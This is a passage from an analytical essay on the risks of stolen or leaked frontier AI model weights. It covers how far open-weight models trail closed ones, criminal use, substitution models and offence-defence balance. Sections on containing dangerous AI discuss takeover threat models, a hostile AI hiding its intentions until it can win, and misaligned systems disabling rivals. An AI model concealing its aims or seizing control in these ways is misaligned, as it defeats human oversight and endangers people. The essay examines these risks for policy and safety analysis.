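These models can also be very cheap to run, so each actor can make more attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run on the simulated network at about $85 for a closed Claude model and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test, so the lower cost partly reflects weaker performance.

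The models' refusals offered little protection. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than American models did. The results may differ because the questions differed. The difference hardly matters for a determined misuser, who can easily remove the refusals.

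For biology, the public evidence is mostly about knowledge. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, the company's leading closed model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. In a trial published in March 2026, novices with access to several leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. The novices used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which open-weight models have since overtaken in general ability. But answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, and neither result measures how much a model raises the probability of a successful attack.

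Evidence of actual crime is harder to interpret. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. This could mean that criminals prefer closed models because they are better. LB.ua reports that underground sellers offer access to them at discounts of up to 97%, and that some promise a replacement if the AI company bans the account. It could also mean that misuse of closed models is more likely to be detected. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the abuse they find on their own services, but nobody can do the same for a model running on a criminal's computer.

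Some criminals appear to be turning to open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight, which followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to actual attacks, and mentions of ransomware fell by about half over the same period, partly because some discussion had probably moved to closed channels. Still, the posts suggest that skilled criminals value a model that nobody monitors even when it isn't the best one available, and they would presumably value a stolen frontier model more.

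### Whether small crimes would give a warning

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that misuse of open-weight models will probably provoke a government response before it becomes catastrophic. He thinks the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly once they begin, citing the September 11 attacks, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. He predicts that if criminals use open-weight AI to cause billions of dollars of damage, governments will ban it long before the internet collapses.

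Alexander makes the same argument about bioterrorism, which he finds more frightening. Most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects that to be enough for governments to panic and act.

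This reasoning doesn't extend to a hostile superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminals don't coordinate to wait, so some will strike early and reveal what AI can do. Alexander therefore thinks people worried about AI should save their political influence for the danger that gives no warning, and he accepts that some people will be harmed in the meantime.

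He thinks the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts between the point where AI doubles an attack's effect and the point where it multiplies it by a thousand. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that even if it doesn't, hacking alone should get people's attention.

As a rough calculation, suppose serious attempts happen at random, once every two years on average. AI's help must double about nine times to go from multiplying an attempt's effect by two to multiplying it by a thousand. If it doubles every four months, this takes three years, and there is a 22% chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in that time. If it doubles every month, this takes nine months, and the chance rises to 69%. But if AI also makes attempts four times as common, the chance falls back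 to 22%. Alexander's reply therefore works only if attempts increase about as quickly as progress shortens the time available. It also requires that the early attempts do limited harm and that investigators discover AI was involved.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, are less willing to wait. They argue that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that we might learn only after a model's release that it had crossed a dangerous threshold. Alexander could agree that the record doesn't prove safety, since he claims only that smaller disasters will come first.

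Leaks weaken his argument in two ways that he does not discuss. He expects harm to increase gradually because he assumes attackers will get slightly better models each time, but a leak could give them several months of progress in a day. And a government warned by a small attack can ban the publication of future models, but it can't retrieve files that people already have.

Developers and governments have already taken some action without a catastrophe to prompt them. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.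 The restrictions therefore had some effect, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Such restrictions also apply only to the version that a company publishes, and a thief inside the company could take the unrestricted one.

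## How long the developer's lead lasts and what a leak adds to other routes

The marginal effect of a leak is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For most purposes, this effect lasts only until the recipient would have had a good enough substitute. If a criminal uses a leaked model in March for something that a freely available model would have allowed in June, the leak has given them a three-month head start and makes little difference to them after that.

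For one recipient and one kind of harm:

Marginal harm = (harm per month with the leaked model − harm per month without it) × months until a substitute arrives

If stolen weights add 0.5 percentage points a month to the chance of a catastrophe, and a substitute arrives after four months, the leak adds about 2 points in total. If the substitute takes a year, the leak adds about 6.

The formula leaves out anything that outlasts the wait, such as a weapon that a group develops during the four months. It also covers only a single theft. A spy who can copy every new model keeps a permanent advantage, because by the time a substitute for one stolen model is available, the spy has the next one.

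### How far behind open-weight models are

Without a leak, most people could still get open-weight models as substitutes, so how many months those models trail the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a leak would matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model's score on a general index with the date a public closed model first scored as well. Epoch AI made similar comparisons with its own indices, and AISI with its hacking tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

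| Estimate | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 (best Chinese model), 6 (best American model) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

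Some of the variation comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark or accidentally train on its questions, and neither is easy with a private one. This may be why the gap on private tests is about twice as large as on public ones.

The length of the lead also depends on the task, even within hacking. AISI found that on short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched a model nearly seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The contrast is sharper for the next version, GLM-5.3, according to figures from its developer, Z.ai, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly higher than Anthropic's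 Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Stealing Mythos 5 would therefore have given an attacker little extra help in finding flaws but a good deal in exploiting them.

This distinction complicates the argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos no longer made much sense. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release in June, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Other models could do some of what Mythos could, but a thief would presumably want Mythos for what they couldn't do.

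Estimates of the lead also depend on the day they are made. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The lead looked even smaller in October, when Moonshot had announced the model but not yet published its weights. Willison notes that the model scored 55 on one general index, above three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

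A more basic problem is that all these methods measure past gaps. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the gap at 3.4 months in June because GLM-5.2 had equalled GPT-5.4, which was that much older. This figure does not measure how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model, which could take longer if that model was an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

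Dario Amodei's estimate of China's lag was higher than most. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), he said in May that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* took the release as a sign that the general gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Both estimates could be right, because the gap may be wider in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 had no successes when the British and American institutes tested it on the most severe kind of software attack.

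Someone who has the weights of a substitute may also be unable to run it. Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up with 64 or more AI chips for running it. Tom's Hardware points out that models small enough for one server or one chip trail the best by much more than four months. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A leak would do little to shorten that wait for people who have only consumer hardware, because a leaked frontier model would need far more hardware than they own.

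A reasonable reading of these estimates is that a leak of a public model would put most recipients three or four months ahead of where they would otherwise be in general ability, and six or seven months ahead in serious hacking ability. None of the estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against extending its results to other subjects.

### The gap to models that nobody has released

All the estimates above start from the day a closed model went on sale, though Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief inside the company could take the model before its release. For example, a developer might finish a model in January and release it in April, three months before an open-weight model equals it in July. A thief who took the model in January would then have it six months before the open-weight equivalent, instead of three.

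Developers mostly keep secret how much better their unreleased models are, but OpenAI has published some figures for perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Perplexity mainly reflects the first stage of training, so we can't use that gap to tell how many months ahead the internal model is in general ability.

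If a company never releases a model, the public gap is an even poorer guide to how long its lead will last. Rivals would have no outputs to train on and might not know what was possible, so a substitute could take longer to appear. A leak would then matter most for models that a developer had judged too dangerous to sell.

### Other ways to get a substitute

Training the best model in the world has been getting more expensive, but matching an older one gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch's speculative estimate is that training it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh as many. The margins of error on the two scores overlap. So even if no weights ever leaked, more and more organisations would be able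 to afford a given capability.

Some of that saving may come from distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation of American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to good work on data, algorithms and scaling. We can't tell from the outside how much each contributed, but this affects how long a lead would last. If Chinese models stay close mainly because of distillation, American companies can widen the gap by protecting their outputs.

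Developers are trying to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is especially useful for training a rival.

Chinese developers also depend on foreign chips, many of which they rent in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In November 2026, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do two quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when it runs a model.

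Tom's Hardware expects that these pressures could widen the gap to nine months. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would instead close in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The report's data also stop at the start of September, before the new chip rule, so the Tom's Hardware forecast seems more plausible for the coming months.

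A longer gap would make a theft matter more. In the example at the start of this section, lengthening the wait from four months to nine would raise the leak's contribution from about 2 points to more than 4. A rival with the stolen weights could also distil the model as much as it liked, with no account bans and with its full reasoning visible. Blocking the other routes therefore gives a rival more reason to steal the weights, although a shortage of chips would also limit what it could do with them.

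### Commey's model of who waits longest

So far we have assumed that everybody waits equally long for a substitute, but Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model in which the wait differs between actors. The paper is mainly about whether a developer should publish a dangerous model, but the same mathematics helps with leaks. It follows Kapoor and colleagues, who argued that we should measure the risk of an open model against the available substitutes.

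In the model, an actor without access finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The chance of finding one in any short period stays constant, at a rate of L per year, so the average wait is 1/L years. The probability of still having nothing after t years is e^(−Lt), where e is about 2.718. If the developer had published the weights at the start, the actor would certainly have them. Publication therefore adds this much to the actor's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to that actor:

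Added capability = q × e^(−Lt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders. These rates imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Opportunists have a rate close to zero. The table gives the added capability as a percentage of q.

| Time since publication | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
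|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% | about 100% |
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | about 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | about 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | about 100% |

After a year, publication has made less difference to adversaries than to defenders, because more of the adversaries would have found an alternative by then. An intelligence agency can steal weights, distil a model or buy access through intermediaries, which the volunteers who maintain free software mostly can't do. Withholding a model to slow down adversaries may therefore delay defenders for longer.

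This does not show that publishing is better. Opportunists gain the most, and the table counts only access, not what people do with it. Publication is also irreversible, and the model might be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publication still adds more to adversaries' capability than to defenders' (0.68 against 0.61 after a year).

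When Commey combines these considerations at his baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, keeping the model closed is third, and publication with minimal restrictions is last. But the ranking changes with the inputs. He tried 2,048 combinations of values, and keeping the model closed was best in 18% of them. That share was 8% with a narrower range of values and 32% with a wider one.

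Unlike publication, a leak lets the thief choose who gets the weights. If a state steals a model in secret, the adversary gains 39% of q after a year and defenders gain nothing. If the thief posts the weights publicly, defenders gain too, but so does anyone who wants to misuse the model and has the hardware to run it.

The model can also estimate the effect of better security. Commey shows that when an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates for those routes add up. Suppose theft accounts for 0.15 (an invented figure) of the adversaries' total rate of 0.95. Perfect security would reduce the total to 0.80, lengthen the average wait from 13 months to 15, and cut the chance that an adversary has a substitute within a year from 61% to 55%. This modest gain would be much larger if theft were the main route, as it may be for an AI model that the developer has never released.

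Commey describes his rates as illustrative, and they look slow compared with the measured gaps. If the average wait is four months, the rate is 3 and publication adds only 5% of q after a year. If the wait is six and a half months, the current gap in hacking, publication adds about 16%.

Some of the model's simplifications matter more for leaks than for publication. In the model, substitutes arrive at a constant rate, so a company that has spent a year copying a capability is no closer to it than on the first day. In reality, substitutes tend to arrive after a partly predictable delay. Actors in the model either have an adequate substitute or have none, so a partly adequate one doesn't count. They also find their substitutes independently, which excludes the case where stolen weights appear on a public website and reach everyone at once.

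### Whether a thief is always behind

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, finds the developers' lead reassuring. He estimates that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones for several years, and he expects this to continue. If the leading companies align their models and the open-weight versions are dangerous, the aligned models will have six months to warn people, prepare and plan. He adds that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists would not be spoiling a solution that the big companies already have.

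Alexander's argument is about models that companies publish on purpose. It does not apply to theft, because somebody can steal the weights as soon as training ends. That model then gives the developer no capability lead over the thief, however far the developer is ahead of everyone else. A careless thief could even be the first to put the model to serious use, starting on the first day, because a careful developer may spend weeks on tests or decide against a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

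Even an intact lead helps only if people use it in time, and Commey has a formula for this. If defenders put protections in place at a rate of m per year, adversaries find substitutes at rate L, and the head start lasts T years, the chance that a defender is ready before the adversaries have the capability is:

m/(m + L) × (1 − e^(−(m + L)T))

In Commey's baseline case, defenders need about five months on average, and a six-month head start gives them a 60% chance. If defenders need two years and adversaries need three months, even a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance. If the adversary steals the model on the first day, their chance is zero.

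The view that a thief stays behind is more convincing when applied to developing the next model, as Alexander argues in a footnote. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because he assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms and that anyone who obtained them could become a leading developer. Today, people who have a model's weights can use it but can't improve on it.

Someone who steals a model would mostly lack chips, methods and people. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes large differences even between established companies. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and leading Chinese companies pay researchers roughly an eighth as much as American ones. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it can't turn this into AI progress without more advanced chips and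 memory. A typical thief would probably be worse off than DeepSeek.

The training methods have become harder to copy. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. These stages need specialised data and practice environments, which a thief doesn't get by taking only the weights.

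The claim that a thief is always behind holds only if the developer keeps improving its models. Suppose a thief can improve models only a fifth as fast as the developer. Six months after the theft, the developer has made six months of progress and the thief 1.2, so the thief is almost five months behind. But if the developer spends those six months on safety work and makes no capability progress, the thief ends up 1.2 months ahead.

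AI that does AI research could change these figures, because a stolen model might do the work of many researchers the thief lacks and help reconstruct the missing methods. If it made research five times as fast, Banerjee's hypothetical figure, the thief would advance at the developer's old speed. A six-month pause by the developer would then leave the thief six months ahead. If the developer instead kept doing research with its own copy, it would make 30 months of progress in those six months and extend its lead. Stealing such a model would therefore make it much more dangerous for the developer to slow down.

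A fivefold gain is probably too high an estimate for the thief, since AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. If AI did all the work, the amount of research would depend largely on computing power, and a thief with a tenth of the developer's chips could run perhaps a tenth as many AI researchers. Limits on chips would then matter more than differences in staff or know-how. This favours the leading companies over criminals and small states, but less clearly over a large government that could take over its country's data centres.

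Amodei relies on the lead for a similar reason. Qian quotes his argument that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian countries, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A theft makes the question harder, since a developer that doesn't know its model has been stolen may plan a pause around a six-month lead it no longer has.

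## Whether other AI systems could contain a dangerous one

A developer that has lost its lead might limit the damage from a stolen model if it and other careful holders have AI systems that can defend against that model. The formula for several draws, in which one failure is enough to cause the harm, would then overstate the risk. How much it overstates the risk depends on how a conflict between AI systems would go.

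### The same leak in three situations

As a made-up example, suppose a developer's system has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a thief's altered copy has an independent 30% chance.

The first sufficiently powerful AI system might take control and keep it. A dangerous one would then cause a disaster before any other system could affect the outcome, while a safe one could stop dangerous systems from following. In that case, a leak would change the risk only by changing which system takes control first.

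Or perhaps any dangerous system can do irreversible harm, for example by releasing an engineered pathogen. In that case, disaster is avoidable only if both the developer's system and the thief's are safe.

Outcomes might instead depend on each holder's share of power. If the thief has 5% of the world's computing power and careful holders have the rest, the thief's system may commit crimes and cause accidents, but the others can contain it.

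| How a conflict goes | Total risk after the leak | What would make the leak worse |
|---|---|---|
| The first powerful system wins outright | 10% if the developer is always first, 15% if the thief is first a quarter of the time | A thief who acts sooner |
| Any dangerous system can do irreversible harm | 37% | More holders |
| Outcomes follow shares of power | About 10% | A thief with more chips, or cheaper attacks |

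Much of the disagreement on LessWrong comes from people picturing different rows of this table. Those who worry mainly about whoever first trains a powerful model tend to expect an outright winner. Those who hope to outcompete dangerous systems need to assume that power decides the outcome. The same model could also belong in different rows depending on the harm, since defenders can repair a hacked computer but can't recall a pathogen.

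### When the first system wins

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of when one AI system can permanently disable its rivals. They assume that the first power-seeking system attacks as soon as it can, and that the next one prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first system wins outright if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how much later the second system starts. Even if attacking and defending take equally long, the attacker wins because of its head start. In one illustration, someone expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days. Under this person's probabilities, the first system wins outright at least 92% of the time.

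A leak can remove the lag between the first system and its nearest rival. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 20, and the rival is 60 days behind. The first system wins, because the rival's defence won't be ready until day 80. If a thief gets a copy of the first system running on the first day, the lag is zero, and the copy finishes its defence ten days before the attack is ready. In this model, a leak can therefore prevent a takeover.

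But a stolen copy of a misaligned system probably has the same aims as the original and little reason to protect anyone from the original. The example is more realistic if the system is obedient and its owner wants to seize power. The model also leaves out bargaining, and every completed defence in it works perfectly.

### Whether many systems are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than humans) than with a single winner. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, so a single winner would give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between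 AI systems could kill human bystanders, and that a single system might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

Having a tenth of the systems aligned helps only if that is enough to protect people. The next table shows the chance that 11 independent systems include enough aligned ones, depending on how many are needed.

| Aligned systems needed, out of 11 | Each 10% likely to be aligned | Each 70% likely to be aligned |
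|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 92% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 31% |

If each AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, 11 systems are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems are enough to contain a dangerous one. If each has a 70% chance, 11 are safer unless containment takes eight or more aligned systems.

When attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, more of the systems have to be aligned to protect people. If a single misaligned system could kill everybody, all 11 would have to be aligned. If each has a 99% chance of being aligned, the chance that all 11 are is about 90%, which is worse than relying on one system.

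Correlation between the systems also weakens the argument. If all 11 are always aligned or misaligned together, the chance of a good outcome is 10% however many aligned systems are needed, so having 11 is no safer than having one. Separately trained models share many of their mistakes but not all of them, so real rivals probably fall somewhere between full correlation and independence.

A leak mostly adds copies of the same model, which are much more alike than models from rival developers. Even if the original is aligned, it was already available to defend people, and the thief may well make the copy worse. The argument that other AI systems could contain a dangerous one is therefore a good reason to want several careful, independent developers, but little reason to favor leaks.

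### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a more exact form of the hope that careful people could keep their share of power. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain about as much influence. The name comes from game theory and doesn't refer to stealing models.

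Other AI systems might contain a dangerous one by copying the strategies that work for it. Suppose 100 equally strong players compete for shares of a fixed total, and 99 of them are careful. If the other player finds a strategy that usually wins more than 1%, the careful players can adopt it too. They can't all win more than 1%, so the advantage disappears. By the same reasoning, a dangerous system that starts with 1% of the world's resources should end up with about 1% of the influence.

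Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in other arguments, and he lists 11 ways it could fail. For it to hold, the careful side needs aligned AI about as capable as its rival's. That side also has to care as much about the distant future, coordinate as well and be no easier to manipulate. It also has to protect living people, who could die in an attack that machines would survive.

Copying an attacker's plan also takes time and knowledge. A sudden attack that leaves no survivors works only for whoever launches it first. A system with 1% of the world's resources has a strong reason to hide until it is ready, and whoever holds the other 99% can't copy a plan they haven't noticed. The problem is especially serious after someone secretly steals a model, because the careful side may not know that anyone else has it.

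The argument also assumes that the total at stake is fixed, but a war can destroy what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two equally strong sides can each launch an attack with a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining everyone. If neither attacks, each wins half the time. The careful side values victory at 100, defeat at 70 and ruin at 0. The reckless side values victory at 100 and everything else at 0, so it prefers attacking (60) to peaceful competition (50). The careful side expects 60 if it attacks first, 42 if it waits for its rival to attack, and 70 if it surrenders. It therefore surrenders despite having half the power, because it cares too much about the possible ruin to copy its rival's strategy.

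In the comments, Wei Dai argued that even if the careful side could see everything its rival did, an AI that defers to its users would act on their mistakes, while an unaligned rival would not have this handicap. Christiano replied that users needn't give orders as specific as starting a car company. They could ask the AI to gain influence for them and keep them in control of it. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing about deferential AI had described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow requests to argue that the AI was safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow methods were only steps towards a more capable system, which would know as much as its rivals about which resources were useful.

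Nobody has yet shown that an AI can be both that deferential and that competitive. Christiano added a simpler failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### The cost of attack and defence

A careful majority can contain a dangerous system only if attacking isn't too cheap. The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Suppose defenders must spend k units of resources for every unit that an attacker spends. If a dangerous system has a share s of all resources, the others can contain it only if:

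1 − s ≥ k × s, or equivalently s ≤ 1/(1 + k)

If containing a dangerous system takes k times its resources, then when k is 1, the other systems can contain one with up to half of all resources. When k is 9, the limit is 10%, and when k is 99, it is 1%. The other systems could contain a thief with 5% of the world's computing power if k was no more than 19, but only by devoting all their resources to defence. If they devoted a tenth, k could be no more than 1.9. As k grows, the outcome depends less on how power is shared and more on whether any dangerous system exists.

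The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides become more capable, even if they improve equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Attackers can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful. They argue that in land invasions and some cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker while there are gaps to exploit, and later favours the defender once the gaps are closed.

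Their cyberattack model concerns flaws in software that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose there are N flaws, and each side independently finds a fraction p of them. The attacker can then use:

N × p(1 − p)

If there are 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10% of them, the attacker has about nine to use. That number rises to 25 when each finds half, falls to nine when each finds 90%, and reaches zero when both find them all. It follows the same formula as the risk added by a second independent draw, because the attacker can use only flaws the defender missed.

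Correlation reduces this number too. If the two sides' discoveries have a correlation of r, the attacker has 1 − r times as many usable flaws as it would with no correlation. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people working in their own ways do, which would favour defenders. A stolen model could have this effect if defenders were already using it to search their own software. It would be more dangerous if its developer had kept it from defenders.

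The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expect defenders to benefit clearly only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies their theory to organisations that lag behind in cyber defence. These organisations might still be at the stage where progress helps attackers after the largest technology companies have moved past it.

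Other kinds of attack may never come to favour defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that biology favours the attacker because developing a treatment takes longer than creating and releasing a new threat, and many existing viruses still have no cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The careful side's advantage in chips and models could therefore help much less against biological attacks than against hacking.

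### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account. A developer noticed signs of a problem in 2024, but work on a fix repeatedly stalled. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the security company Calif independently reported the same underlying fault on the same day.

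AI helped find and test the flaws. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said the flaws were decades old but that showing how to exploit them was close to the limit of what human researchers could do. Frontier AI models made this much easier.

The simultaneous reports fit the idea that AI tools tend to find the same flaws, although one coincidence is weak evidence. But AI had sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. The team made the fix its top priority on 11 August and released it ten weeks later. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, and a person still makes every decision about a patch.

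News of the flaws then spread before the fix was ready. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate on 20 October, and PHP moved its release forward by a day. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The next morning, another company released patched software more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix. By the official release, more than 100 internet addresses had used scanning tools named after the flaws. Some of these scans may have been harmless, since senders labelled about a third of such traffic up to the following midday as defensive.

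Defenders also acted quickly. Linux distributors had received the patches in advance, and the internet company Cloudflare set up filters to protect its customers' websites. Some organisations, including London's Metropolitan Police, took their sites offline. Many others were slow or unable to update. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions no longer under active support. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* cites an estimate that more than 34.4 million installations were still vulnerable on 23 October.

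Even so, nobody had reported mass exploitation by the end of the month. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. A security consultant quoted in the article had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but warned that "nobody can see the whole internet". In the most serious case described in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, attackers took over 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public.

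The case shows that the internet can get through the early exposure of a very serious flaw without a disaster, at least when defenders have found it first, but good defence may not have been the main reason. An attacker has to adapt PHP2Shell to each target, which makes it hard to use on a large scale. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models adapted the attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried failed. Criminals with a stolen frontier model might therefore have done much more damage, so the outcome is poor evidence that the world could cope with a leak of the best models.

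We also can't infer from one success how often defenders will succeed. We know about this flaw because researchers reported it, whereas an attacker who found one first would try to keep it secret. Developers could also release a software patch within hours of finishing it, which is impossible with a vaccine.

### Defences that people might refuse

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that containing dangerous AI with roughly human-level general intelligence or more could require measures that people would not accept. Such a system might spread pathogens or start a nuclear war, and a helpful AI could do little about either once it had begun. Careful people also obey laws, worry about bystanders and hesitate to let their own AI act freely, while a dangerous AI has none of these limits. The surest defence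 might be to stop others from running dangerous systems at all, perhaps by controlling the world's chips or breaking into other people's computers.

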